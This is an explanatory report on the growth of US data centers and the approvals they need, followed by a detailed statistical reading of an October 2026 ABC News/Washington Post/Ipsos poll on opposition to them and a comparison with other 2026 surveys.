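# Public opposition to new data centers in the United States and the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll

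## What data centers are and who decides where they are built

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 found that 66% of Americans oppose building new data centers in the United States. Opposition rises to 72% for a new data center in the respondent's own community (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

A data center houses computers that store and process data. Email, bank records, streaming video and AI chatbots all depend on data centers, which range from a few rented rooms in an office building to campuses larger than some towns.

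### What a data center contains

The computers, called servers, stand in rows of tall metal cabinets. The rest of the building holds the equipment that keeps them running, including transformers, batteries, backup generators and fiber-optic cables. It also holds a lot of cooling machinery, because nearly all the electricity the servers use becomes heat.

The industry measures a data center's size by electric power more often than by floor space. The *US Data Center Map*, from the research firm Cleanview, separates power capacity, the electricity a campus can draw, from IT capacity, the part that reaches the servers and chips. The rest powers cooling and other equipment. Both capacities are measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is roughly the average electricity use of 800 American homes, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW).

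Data centers have existed for decades. *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* (S&P Global, 2026) traces the current rush to build them to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and other companies raced to build computing for their own AI systems. Training such a system means running thousands of specialized chips together, often for weeks or months, while the software adjusts itself to enormous amounts of data. Answering users' questions afterwards takes still more computing. The chips sit close together and run hot, so AI training needs more energy and more efficient cooling than ordinary computing does.

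Cleanview lists 351 data center buildings online in 2016 and 1,262 in 2026, excluding those whose opening year it does not know. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. In December 2024, before companies announced many of the largest campuses now under construction, the laboratory projected that this share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

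It is hard to say how many of these buildings are "AI data centers". Cleanview does not label them that way because most new campuses can run both AI and ordinary cloud computing (storage and processing that customers rent over the internet).

### From a few rooms to a few thousand megawatts

Equinix, a company that rents out space for other firms' computers, runs data centers of conventional size. In 2025 it had 91 in the US with a total IT capacity of 995 MW, or about 11 MW each, according to the analysis firm ABI Research. A data center of this kind may not need its own land. The industry directory Data Center Map lists facilities that occupy a single room, provided they have at least ten cabinets, according to its *About our Data* page.

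Data centers for the biggest technology companies are called "hyperscale". The law firm Orrick puts the threshold at 100 MW in *Megawatts to Megabytes* (2025). Cleanview defines the term by the customer, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, and adds that these campuses usually draw hundreds of megawatts. Builders often assemble them from repeated units of about 2,000 square meters (half an acre) and add units as demand grows.

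The largest operating campus in the country is Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Shelby County, Tennessee. Cleanview lists its power capacity as 1,836 MW, and construction is under way to raise that to 2,844 MW. Its capacity is roughly that of 170 average Equinix sites, though this slightly overstates the difference because the Colossus 2 figure includes power for cooling and Equinix's does not. Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will have a capacity of 6,500 MW if the company completes it as planned. Cleanview tracks 129 campuses with plans for 1 GW or more.

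Stratos, a proposed campus in Box Elder County, Utah, is the extreme case for land use. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the site at about 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan. It also gives a power draw of 9 GW (9,000 MW) but describes that figure as speculation. Even a much smaller Stratos would be far larger than any data center now operating.

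### How many there are

The United States has no official count or central register of data centers, and companies often keep their plans quiet for as long as they can. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that Meta, for instance, has worked through a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Private firms therefore compile their own lists, and their totals depend heavily on what each firm counts as one data center.

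Cleanview's list of November 6, 2026 has 4,592 data centers, of which 1,419 are operating, 571 are under construction and 2,602 are planned. Each data center on the list is a single building, and the buildings are spread across 1,532 campuses.

Data Center Map counts facilities, a looser unit that can be a whole building or some rooms in one. Ten companies with separate data centers in one building could therefore add ten to its total but only one to Cleanview's. Data Center Map also includes more small sites. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of Data Center Map's data as of February 2026, found more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 in development. The second number includes "land banked" sites, where a company holds land but has no known construction plan.

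LandGate, which sells data on land and energy, has the longest list of the three. It includes 6,561 projects, 3,045 of which are not yet operating (Hispa, 2026, *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report*).

| Source and date | What it counts | Operating | Not yet operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | Buildings | 1,419 | 3,173 |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | Campuses | 555 | 977 |
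| Seets and Radde, February 2026 | Facilities, including rooms within a building | 3,068 | 1,556 |
| Hispa, November 2026 | Projects | 3,516 | 3,045 |

Older Cleanview figures, which Reuters cited in June 2026, still circulate: 710 operating data centers and 1,062 planned projects. The 710 cannot be compared with November's 1,419 to measure growth. The number of data centers cannot have doubled in five months, because Cleanview's own records show that the country took most of a decade to add 900 buildings. Cleanview has probably changed what it counts, but the June figure matches neither the buildings nor the campuses in the November list, and Reuters did not say what the figure covered.

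The totals for planned data centers are less certain than those for operating ones. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, newer developers (a developer is the company that proposes and builds a data center) tend to announce early-stage, gigawatt-scale projects with aggressive timetables, and it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center. Some of these projects will never be built. Cleanview's count of 571 under construction is more reliable because the firm checks satellite images and includes a project only after work on the ground has begun. Announcements are still speeding up. Hispa counted 819 new projects from January through October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025.

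### Who builds, who rents and who supplies the power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build many of the largest campuses for their own use. By Hispa's tally, the four companies' capital budgets for 2026 total roughly $720 to $740 billion, which covers this construction and their other planned spending worldwide.

Other developers build data centers to rent out. Some, such as Equinix, lease space in one building to many tenants, an arrangement called colocation. Others build a whole building or campus for a single large customer. According to the online tracker *Every data center we're tracking*, the developer QTS built a data center near Atlanta that Microsoft rents and may be using to provide computing to OpenAI. Residents may therefore meet one company at the public hearing, learn later that a second will run the computers, and never hear of the AI firm that uses them.

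Data center space to rent is scarce, with only 1.4% vacant in the country's main rental markets in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported in Vincent (2026), *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*. By then, Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia, long the center of the industry, in the amount under construction.

The electricity normally comes from the local utility over the public grid. A large new customer may have to wait years for a connection, but a growing number of developers have decided to build gas-fired power plants beside their data centers. This is called "behind-the-meter" power because it does not pass through the utility's meter. In a June 2026 report, Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, identified 59 data centers with such plans. Their combined capacity was about 90 GW, which Thomas estimated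 to be about nine times the power of New York City and more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that the announced total had passed 100 GW by October.

Most of that is only planned, but the amount operating had nearly doubled since June and the amount under construction had roughly quadrupled. Thomas names Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, as one of the largest buyers.

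### Who decides

No single office approves a data center. Cleanview compiles its list of data centers from rezonings, building permits, air permits and utility filings, and a developer may have to deal with a different authority for each.

**Local governments control land use.** Cities and counties divide their territory into zones and decide what owners may build in each. Farmland zoning seldom allows large industrial buildings, so a developer who wants to build on a field outside town will usually need a rezoning, in which the local government changes what the owner may build on that land. Elsewhere, the project may need a special permit. Either way, there is normally a public hearing and a vote. In Indianapolis, the Metropolitan Development Commission oversees this process, and in June 2026 it was considering a $2 billion proposal from the developer DC Blox. If the zoning already allows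 data centers, the developer may need little more than a building permit, and neighbors may have no vote to attend.

Communities with no experience of the industry increasingly have to make these decisions. Seets and Radde found that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39% of the planned sites are in counties that have no data center. The South has nearly half of the planned sites and the Midwest about a quarter.

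Local control also gives opponents of AI something to vote on. Brookings points out that AI itself is hard to fight because technology firms largely control how it spreads, but a data center needs a local permit.

**State commissions set the electricity rates of investor-owned utilities.** The county boards that approve data centers do not control these rates. The governor appoints the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some. A utility proposes its rates, other parties may contest them, and the commission rules. The commission can also approve a large-load tariff, which sets special terms meant to make very large customers pay the costs they cause. These rulings directly affect the bills of other ratepayers, the households and businesses that buy power at regulated rates. Many commissions also decide whether a utility may build new power plants.

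State utility commissions have less authority over some sources of power. City-owned utilities and customer-owned rural cooperatives generally set their own rates, though in some states the commission reviews them. A developer with its own gas plant may buy little power from any utility, and then depends more on the agency that issues air permits, usually a state environmental department.

**States grant tax exemptions.** They commonly exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax, which saves a lot of money for owners who fill buildings with expensive chips and replace them every few years. These exemptions require a state law, but the law may let an economic development office decide which projects qualify. Cities and counties can often reduce property tax as well. As lieutenant governor of Ohio, Jon Husted backed tax breaks for data centers and urged towns to build them.

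State governments have broader powers. Local zoning authority comes from the state, so a legislature can narrow it, either to make projects easier to approve or to restrict them. Governors can also act through executive orders. In 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed one that set new rules for how the state authorizes data centers.

**Federal agencies control some permits and federal land.** A developer doesn't need a general federal license to build a data center on private land, but may need specific permits, such as one from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland. A gas plant must meet federal Clean Air Act standards even where a state agency issues the permit. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale power sales and long-distance transmission in most of the country, which affects the costs that state regulators later consider when setting electricity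 rates. President Donald Trump has told federal agencies to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, which can shorten the federal part of the process but doesn't change local zoning.

The federal government has much more freedom to decide what is built on its own land, because local zoning has little force there. It was considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, 17 of them involving campuses, according to land records cited in DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*.

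## What the October 2026 poll asked and found

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered opposition both to data centers in general and to one near people's homes. The distinction matters because local governments control land use. Ipsos, a polling company, interviewed 2,545 American adults from October 9 to 13, 2026. ABC News published the findings on AI and data centers on October 21, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

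The poll was largely about those elections. Its topline, which gives the exact questions and overall results (Ipsos, 2026), begins with questions about how likely people were to vote and which party they preferred for the House of Representatives (Democrats led by 52% to 44% among likely voters). Ipsos then asked which party people trusted on 13 issues, and half of the respondents had AI on their list. The data-center questions came after that, so many people had already thought about AI as a political issue. Earlier questions can affect later answers, but we can't tell from the results whether that happened here.

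Respondents filled in the questionnaire online and could skip questions. They had no interviewer to impress, which is an advantage over telephone polls on controversial subjects.

### How Ipsos finds its respondents

The respondents belong to KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel, which means Ipsos recruits members by random sampling and does not let people sign themselves up. Many cheaper online polls rely on volunteers, and may overrepresent people who like giving opinions or earning small rewards in ways that are hard to correct.

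Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ipsos KnowledgePanel® and 5K Omnibus Methodology* describes how the panel works, in connection with a different survey from October 2025. Ipsos recruited panelists by dialing random telephone numbers until 2009, when it switched to home addresses as more households came to have only cellphones. It divides the US Postal Service's list of addresses into groups by location and population, and draws a random sample from each. Ipsos sends the chosen households an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and another letter. It also telephones those that haven't replied, if it can match a number to the address.

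Households can join the panel by mail, by phone or on a website. Ipsos gives those without an internet connection a device and free internet service. This matters for a poll about technology because a panel limited to people already online would leave out some of those who use technology least.

Members typically get no more than one survey a week, and Ipsos uses raffles and other small rewards to encourage them to keep answering. For each survey, it draws a sample from the panel, giving people from underrepresented groups a higher chance of selection. Ipsos invited 7,730 members to take the October 2025 survey, and 5,357 (69%) completed it. That is a high rate for a survey, but it counts only people who had already joined the panel, not the households that ignored the original letters.

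Some kinds of people still answer more often than others, and Ipsos corrects for this by weighting. Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 15% of the respondents. Each of them would then count as 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.33 people, and everyone else would count as slightly less than one. Adjusting for one characteristic, such as age, can upset the balance on another, such as education, so the software adjusts for each one repeatedly until all of them match the population. This is called raking. In the October 2025 survey, the characteristics included gender, age, race, education, income, region and whether a person lived in a metropolitan area. Ipsos also trims extreme weights so that a few unusual respondents don't count for too much.

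Correcting for age alone would probably change this poll's results little. Opposition to a local data center was 80% among adults under 30 and 72% overall. If under-30s are a fifth of all adults, opposition among older adults must be about 70%. Counting under-30s as 15% of the sample instead of 20% would lower the overall result by only half a point.

But weighting can only correct for characteristics that Ipsos measures. A household that avoids computers might also turn down the free device, and respondents of the same age, income and education may not share its opinion of data centers. The resulting error could go in either direction, and no formula gives its size.

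### The margin of error

The margin of sampling error is how far a poll result would usually be from the result of asking the whole population, counting only chance in who was sampled. Ipsos gives it as plus or minus 2 percentage points for all 2,545 adults and 2.2 points for the 2,032 registered voters. Ipsos asked some questions of a random half of the sample, 1,271 to 1,274 people, and the margin for those questions is 2.8 points.

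The standard formula for a simple random sample is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if Ipsos ran the same poll many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For the 66% who oppose building new data centers in the country, the calculation goes as follows:

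- 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244
- 0.2244 ÷ 2,545 = 0.0000882
- √0.0000882 = 0.00939
- 1.96 × 0.00939 = 0.0184, or about 1.8 percentage points

The published margin is slightly larger for two reasons. Pollsters usually quote the margin for a result of 50%, where the formula gives its highest value (1.94 points for this sample). They also account for weighting. Counting some people more than others makes a sample less precise, as if it were smaller, and a number called the design effect measures this loss. The formula multiplies by the design effect inside the square root. In the October 2025 survey it was 1.07, which raised the margin for 5,357 people from 1.34 to 1.39 points.

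The margins of error Ipsos published for the October 2026 poll are consistent with a design effect of at most about 1.07. At that design effect, the margin of error on the 66% would be 1.9 points, for a range of roughly 64% to 68%.

This assumes that the full sample answered the question. ABC News reported that several questions went to half the sample but did not say which ones. If the national data-center question went to half, the margin before weighting is 2.6 points and the range is roughly 63% to 69%. Opponents are a clear majority in both cases. A larger error would have to come from something other than random sampling, such as the wording of the question or the kind of people who join panels.

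### Answers about data centers

Against the 66% of adults who oppose building new data centers nationally, 30% support it. The other 4% or so gave neither answer.

ABC News paraphrased the two questions in its story, describing one as about "the construction of new data centers in the U.S." and the other as about "building a new data center in their community". Neither description mentions size. If the questions didn't either, the 72% who opposed a local data center may include both people who imagined an ordinary office building with some computers in it and people who imagined a gas-powered campus the size of a town. ABC News reported how strongly people felt about AI but didn't separate strong from mild opposition to data centers, so its figures don't distinguish people who would spend an evening at a zoning hearing from those who would merely prefer that a data center be built elsewhere.

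ABC News broke down the local result by party, age and type of community:

| Group | Oppose a new data center in their community |
| --- | --- |
| All adults | 72% |
| Democrats | 81% |
| Independents | 76% |
| Republicans | 58% |
| Under 30 | 80% |
| 65 or older | 69% |
| Rural | 78% |
| Suburban | 72% |
| Urban | 69% |

Majorities of both parties oppose a data center near them. The Republican majority is the smallest in the table and the one sampling error could most easily erase. ABC News said only that the margins of error for these groups are larger than the margin for the whole sample. For comparison, a Reuters/Ipsos survey of November 6 to 9, which used the same panel, had a margin of 2.4 points for all 1,705 respondents, 4.3 points for the 538 Democrats and 4.6 points for the 477 Republicans, according to Ipsos (2026).

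If Republicans made up the same share of the October sample, it included about 710 Republicans. Before weighting, the margin of error on the 58% who oppose a local data center would then be 3.6 points, or 5.1 points if only half of them were asked the question. Even at the bottom of the wider range, about 53% of Republicans are opposed. The 23-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is also far too large to be due to sampling error.

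Differences between types of community are less certain. Opposition is nine points higher in rural areas, where two-thirds of planned data centers would go, than in urban ones. If the poll had 500 rural and 750 urban respondents, for example, the margin of error on that difference would be about five points, or about seven if half the sample answered the question. The difference is therefore probably real but could be small. The three-point difference between suburbs and cities could easily be due to chance.

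Much less is known about how the parties divide on building data centers in the country as a whole. ABC News reported no national figure for Democrats, independents, or Republicans as a whole. Support was highest, at 53%, among MAGA Republicans (Republicans who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement). They are about six in ten of all Republicans, so support in the whole party would be about 32% if no other Republicans supported construction. It can't be higher than 53%, because no group exceeds the MAGA figure. Most Republicans may well oppose new data centers nationally, but the poll can't be cited as showing this, because the published numbers also allow a slim majority in favor.

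The 53% figure for MAGA Republicans is also uncertain. By the same estimate, the poll included about 430 of them, which would put the margin of error at nearly five points, so they could plausibly be evenly split.

These figures are for all adults, and about a fifth of the sample was not registered to vote. Candidates would want the results among voters, but ABC News did not report them for the data-center questions.

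### The gap between the national and local answers

Opposition to a local data center is six points higher than opposition to construction nationally. The precision of this estimate depends on whether everyone was asked both questions or the sample was randomly split, with each half asked one. ABC News did not report which method the poll used.

If all 2,545 people answered both questions, much of the sampling error cancels out in the gap between the two percentages. A sample that happened to include too many people who dislike data centers would make both percentages too high but would hardly change the gap. Only people who answered the two questions differently affect it. If 11% of respondents opposed only a local data center and 5% opposed only national construction, the gap would be six points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

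If separate halves answered, each half has its own luck. One might contain too many opponents while the other contains too few, and the errors no longer cancel. The margin on the gap is then:

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,271 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,274) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

The true gap could then be anywhere from about two points to nearly ten. The measured gap of six points exceeds the margin of error in either case, so Americans almost certainly object more to a data center in their own community.

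Asking everyone both questions is more precise, but the first answer can influence the second. Someone who has just supported data centers for the country may feel obliged to accept one nearby to be consistent, or may notice the contrast and oppose one in their own town. Asking the questions together would then affect the size of the gap. Putting each question to a separate random half of the sample avoids this problem.

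The share of Americans who object only to a local data center could be larger than the 6-point difference between the two percentages, because some people may hold the opposite view. Someone in a struggling town, for example, might worry about how much power the whole industry uses but welcome the tax revenue from a local data center. For every person like that, there must be another who objects only to a local data center, in addition to the original 6%.

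The share of adults who oppose a local data center but not national construction could be anywhere from 6% to 34%. The upper limit is hard to believe, because it would require everyone who doesn't oppose national construction to oppose a local data center. At least 38% of adults must oppose both, since 66% oppose national construction and 72% oppose a local data center. To measure the group that objects only locally, Ipsos would need to ask the same respondents both questions and publish how the answers combine.

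### Answers about AI

Americans were also more negative than positive about AI, although by a smaller margin. ABC News reported that 57% consider it bad for society and 42% consider it good. Only 2% called it extremely good, and 17% called it extremely bad. The negative view was most common among adults under 30, at 65%, compared with 53% among those 40 and older.

People were more generous about AI's effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good for them personally and 49% bad.

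Opposition to data centers overlaps with negative opinion of AI, but it also includes people who think AI is good for society. The poll found that 42% of adults think AI is good for society and 72% oppose a data center in their community, so at least 14% must hold both views. Republicans lean slightly toward calling AI good for society, by 51% to 47%, yet 58% of them oppose a data center nearby. Most Democrats (63%) and independents (58%) call AI bad for society.

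Ipsos then asked about particular risks and benefits. The table gives the share who see a "high risk" of each harm or a "big chance" of each benefit:

| Possible effect of AI's growth | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk: hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Risk: elimination of many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
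| Risk: people unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Risk: more economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Risk: human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Benefit: easier everyday tasks | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Benefit: US dominance in AI | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Benefit: more productive people | 20% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Benefit: many new jobs | 13% | 9% | Not reported | 17% |

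About as many people see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction as see a big chance that it will make everyday tasks easier. The answers about jobs are the most relevant to data centers, because developers often promise jobs. 65% see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, and 52% see little or no chance that it will create many. These answers concern AI in general and don't directly measure views about construction or maintenance jobs at a particular site.

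Majorities in both parties also think the federal government is doing too little to regulate AI. Two-thirds of adults hold this view, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 22% of adults think the government is doing about the right amount. Two-thirds of adults also disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but Republicans are divided. ABC News found that 80% of MAGA Republicans approve, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

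Democrats gain only a little from this dissatisfaction. Asked which party they trust to handle AI, 26% of adults chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally, while 49% trusted neither. This question went to half the sample, and the margin of error on the Democrats' seven-point lead is about 3.7 points. The parties were roughly level on AI in the previous poll of the series, an April survey of 2,560 adults from the same panel (Ipsos, 2026). Both parties scored higher on each of the other 12 issues in the October poll, including the economy, crime and immigration. The next highest share trusting neither party was 41%, on reducing corruption in government.

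## How the result compares with other polls

Most pollsters ask about a data center near people's homes. In six of the main surveys of 2026, between 50% and 75% of respondents opposed one, so the 72% in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll is near the top of the range. The poll also found that 66% oppose building data centers in the country as a whole. That figure is harder to compare with other polls, because fewer pollsters ask about national construction and their questions differ more. It is higher than most of their results, but close to the 64% in a June Reuters/Ipsos survey.

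The six surveys reached people in different ways. Live interviewers dialed random landline and cellphone numbers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), Embold Research texted registered voters a link to an online questionnaire for Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet. Pulse Opinion Research interviewed likely voters by telephone and online for Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

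YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports a survey for The Economist. For that series, YouGov (2026) selects adult citizens from an opt-in panel. PF Global, a London polling company, conducted the survey reported in Politico's *Poll* (2026).

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | For | Against | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
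| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | "support or oppose the building of an AI data center in your community" | 24% | 65% | 11% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | 4,531 people | Attitude to a data center in their community | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Heatmap/Embold | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" | – | 75% | – |
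| Economist/YouGov | August 28–31 | Adult citizens, usually about 1,600 | Support or oppose a new data center in their community | – | Nearly two-thirds | – |
| Politico/PF Global | October | Americans | Data centers within three miles of their home | – | 50% | – |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | Support or oppose the project "if there was a proposal to build a data center in your community" | 35% | 57% | 8% |

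Questions without quotation marks are paraphrases, and a dash means the headline results didn't include that share. The Rasmussen wording is the June version from Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), and the November version may differ slightly.

### Near home or anywhere in the country

The polling firm Change Research asked about three distances in each of its surveys, so its results show the effect of place without a change of pollster. The table gives the shares of registered voters for and against construction, from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026):

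| Date | Across the United States | In their local area | On property near their home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 65% for, 14% against | 51% for, 26% against | 37% for, 40% against |
| December 2025 | 45% for, 42% against | 36% for, 52% against | 23% for, 64% against |
| April 2026 | 36% for, 53% against | 25–26% for, 65% against | 17–18% for, 73–74% against |

In April, opposition to data centers was 12 points higher when people were asked about their local area than when they were asked about the country, and another eight or nine points higher for property near their home. The gap between local and national opposition was also 12 points in March 2025 and 10 in December, although both had grown a lot. In the October ABC News poll, the gap was only six points. National opposition may have risen more than local opposition since April, or the smaller gap may come from how the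 two pollsters worded their questions.

Data centers attract more local opposition than other buildings do, though some of it is ordinary reluctance to have anything large built nearby. In August, the polling firm Public First asked about ten kinds of local development for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants the country to build more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46% of adults opposed a data center in their community, compared with 33% for a power plant or other electric infrastructure and 23% for a warehouse.

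Politico's survey found 50% opposition, the lowest of the six surveys, and distance doesn't explain the difference. Its question specified three miles, which is closer than the far side of many people's communities, so it should have produced more opposition than the others.

The ABC News figure of 66% should be compared with other answers about the country as a whole:

| Survey | Question about the country | For | Against | Neither |
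| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change Research, April | Building data centers nationally | 35–37% | 51–55% | 10–12% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Whether building data centers at a rapid pace is mainly a good thing | 33% | 64% | 3% |
| ITIF/Public First, August | Building more data centers to train AI models | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Economist/YouGov, August | Whether new data centers are good or bad for the country | 20% | 51% | 29% |
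| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Building new data centers in the US | 30% | 66% | 4% |

The Reuters/Ipsos result is the closest, but someone could object to building "at a rapid pace" and still accept slower construction. An August poll of likely Pennsylvania voters by The Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University also came fairly close. The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reports that about 60% didn't want the US to build data centers for AI.

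A survey published in July by the climate coalition America Is All In (2026) is the clearest exception. Support for building data centers in the US exceeded opposition by nine points, although more people opposed them in their own community. When asked for their general opinion of data centers, 26% of respondents chose "not sure".

### People who don't take a side

Reuters/Ipsos and Rasmussen Reports both found that 57% opposed a local data center, but they found different levels of support. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, only 14% were okay with a data center nearby, while 35% supported one in the Rasmussen survey.

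The answer options probably account for much of this. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 29% were neither opposed to a local data center nor okay with one, but only 3% took no side on rapid construction nationwide. People are unlikely to have been that much less decided about their own community than about the country. More likely, the local question had a middle or "unsure" option and the national one didn't. This would also explain why opposition in that survey was lower locally (57%) than nationally (64%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

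In the Economist/YouGov survey of May 29 to June 1, respondents could answer the question about the country with "neither good nor bad" or "don't know", as well as four degrees of good and bad, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). Only about 4% of people in the ABC News poll took neither side, so it probably didn't offer such options.

One way to make the results more comparable is to leave out everyone who took neither side:

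share opposed among those who chose = opposed ÷ (in favor + opposed)

Among respondents who took a side, opposition in the August Economist/YouGov poll is 51 ÷ (20 + 51), or 72%. The ABC News figure rises from 66% to 69%, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure from 64% to 66%. The three results were up to 15 points apart but are now within six points of each other, and the original ABC News result of 66% looks quite typical of national opinion in the second half of 2026. The figure for the ITIF question about training AI models remains much lower, at 52%.

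The local results still differ widely after the same calculation, with opposition at 62% in the Rasmussen survey, 73% in the Quinnipiac University survey and 80% in the Reuters/Ipsos survey. The calculation also assumes that undecided people would divide like everyone else if a pollster pressed them. That may be wrong, because many of them may know and care little about data centers.

Even the "neither" column combines different kinds of respondents. When a question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) offers "Not sure", the "No answer" category contains only people who skipped the question online or refused it by telephone. Otherwise, it also includes telephone respondents who said they didn't know. A small "No answer" figure therefore doesn't always mean nearly everyone has an opinion.

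A large undecided group might explain why Politico found 50% opposition. Public First conducted Politico's July survey, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In Public First's August survey for ITIF, 28% of respondents neither supported nor opposed local data centers. If Politico's question worked similarly, supporters may make up much less than the other 50%.

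### How the question describes a data center

One survey found more support than opposition even for a local data center. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which RMG Research conducted online on May 5 and 6, put support at 49% and opposition at 40%, with 11% not sure. In the same month, Gizmodo reported that Heatmap's survey found 71% opposition, and *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that Gallup found seven in ten opposed.

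RMG's description of a data center is a likely reason its result differs from the others. RMG told respondents that data centers run the fast internet connections behind remote work, schooling, telehealth and streaming, and also mentioned social media and smartphones. It didn't mention AI, electricity or water. Gallup asked about an "AI data center", and Heatmap's introduction listed AI along with the internet and apps.

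But leaving out AI probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In April, Change Research tested two descriptions of data centers among 2,702 registered voters, one as powering technologies such as AI and the other only as storing information and processing data. Opposition to data centers nationally was 55% when the description mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't. If half the sample saw each version, the margin of sampling error on that difference is about four points, so the effect could be close to zero. The two versions gave almost identical results for local construction and for property near home.

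A test at the California Institute of Technology also found little effect. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, surveyed 2,247 registered voters through YouGov in December 2025. All read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water to train an AI model in July 2022, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity that month. A random third got only those figures. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. The rest also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter.

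More than 60% opposed a local data center and more than a quarter were unsure. These shares differed little between the groups, so the comparisons neither reassured nor alarmed people.

Random assignment makes such tests much more informative than a comparison of two polls. Apart from the wording they see, the groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. But each test covers only the words its designers changed. Everyone in the Caltech survey read about AI, water and electricity, so it can't show how people would have answered without that information. Change Research's plainer description contained nothing as attractive as telehealth or streaming.

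The tests therefore don't show how much RMG's description raised support. Its sample may have been friendlier to data centers to begin with. In the same poll, 42% chose a candidate who would build data centers for jobs and tax revenue, and 41% chose one who would ban them because of their energy and water use. That question named the main objections, so the near-even split may reflect a friendlier sample. But respondents had just read the favorable description, which may have influenced this answer too. A pollster would have to show RMG's description to a random half of a sample and a plainer one to the other half to separate the two explanations.

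A data center's purpose can affect public support more than the mere mention of AI does. In ITIF's August survey of 2,007 adults, 42% supported building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed it. For data centers that train AI models, support was 31% and opposition 33%. The 42% is a plurality, although ITIF calls it a majority.

In that question, the building's only purpose is to train AI, while in Change Research's, AI is just one example of what it does. The list of purposes may also have encouraged people to rank them against each other. In ordinary use, the words "data center" may already make most people think of AI, so naming it adds little. Researchers at the University of Virginia randomly assigned people to evaluate a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. They concluded that people judge the other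 three on their own merits but judge data centers by what they think of the AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

Attaching conditions to new data centers can also change people's answers. In an August survey by Echelon Insights, likely voters favored a ban on data centers near them by 52% to 33%, but Opinion Today reports that they switched to allowing them under conditions on electricity rates, property taxes and other benefits. Many people who tell pollsters they're opposed may have in mind a data center that offers them nothing.

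### Opposition in repeated surveys

The best evidence of a change in opinion comes from pollsters who repeat a question. If a pollster's method always overstates opposition by five points, the measured change will still be correct, because the error cancels when the earlier result is subtracted from the later one.

In Politico's survey, opposition to data centers within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In August 2025, Heatmap found that 43% of registered voters supported a data center near where they lived and 42% opposed one, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026). By February 2026, Heatmap found 28% in support and 52% opposed. Opposition then reached 71% in May and 75% in August.

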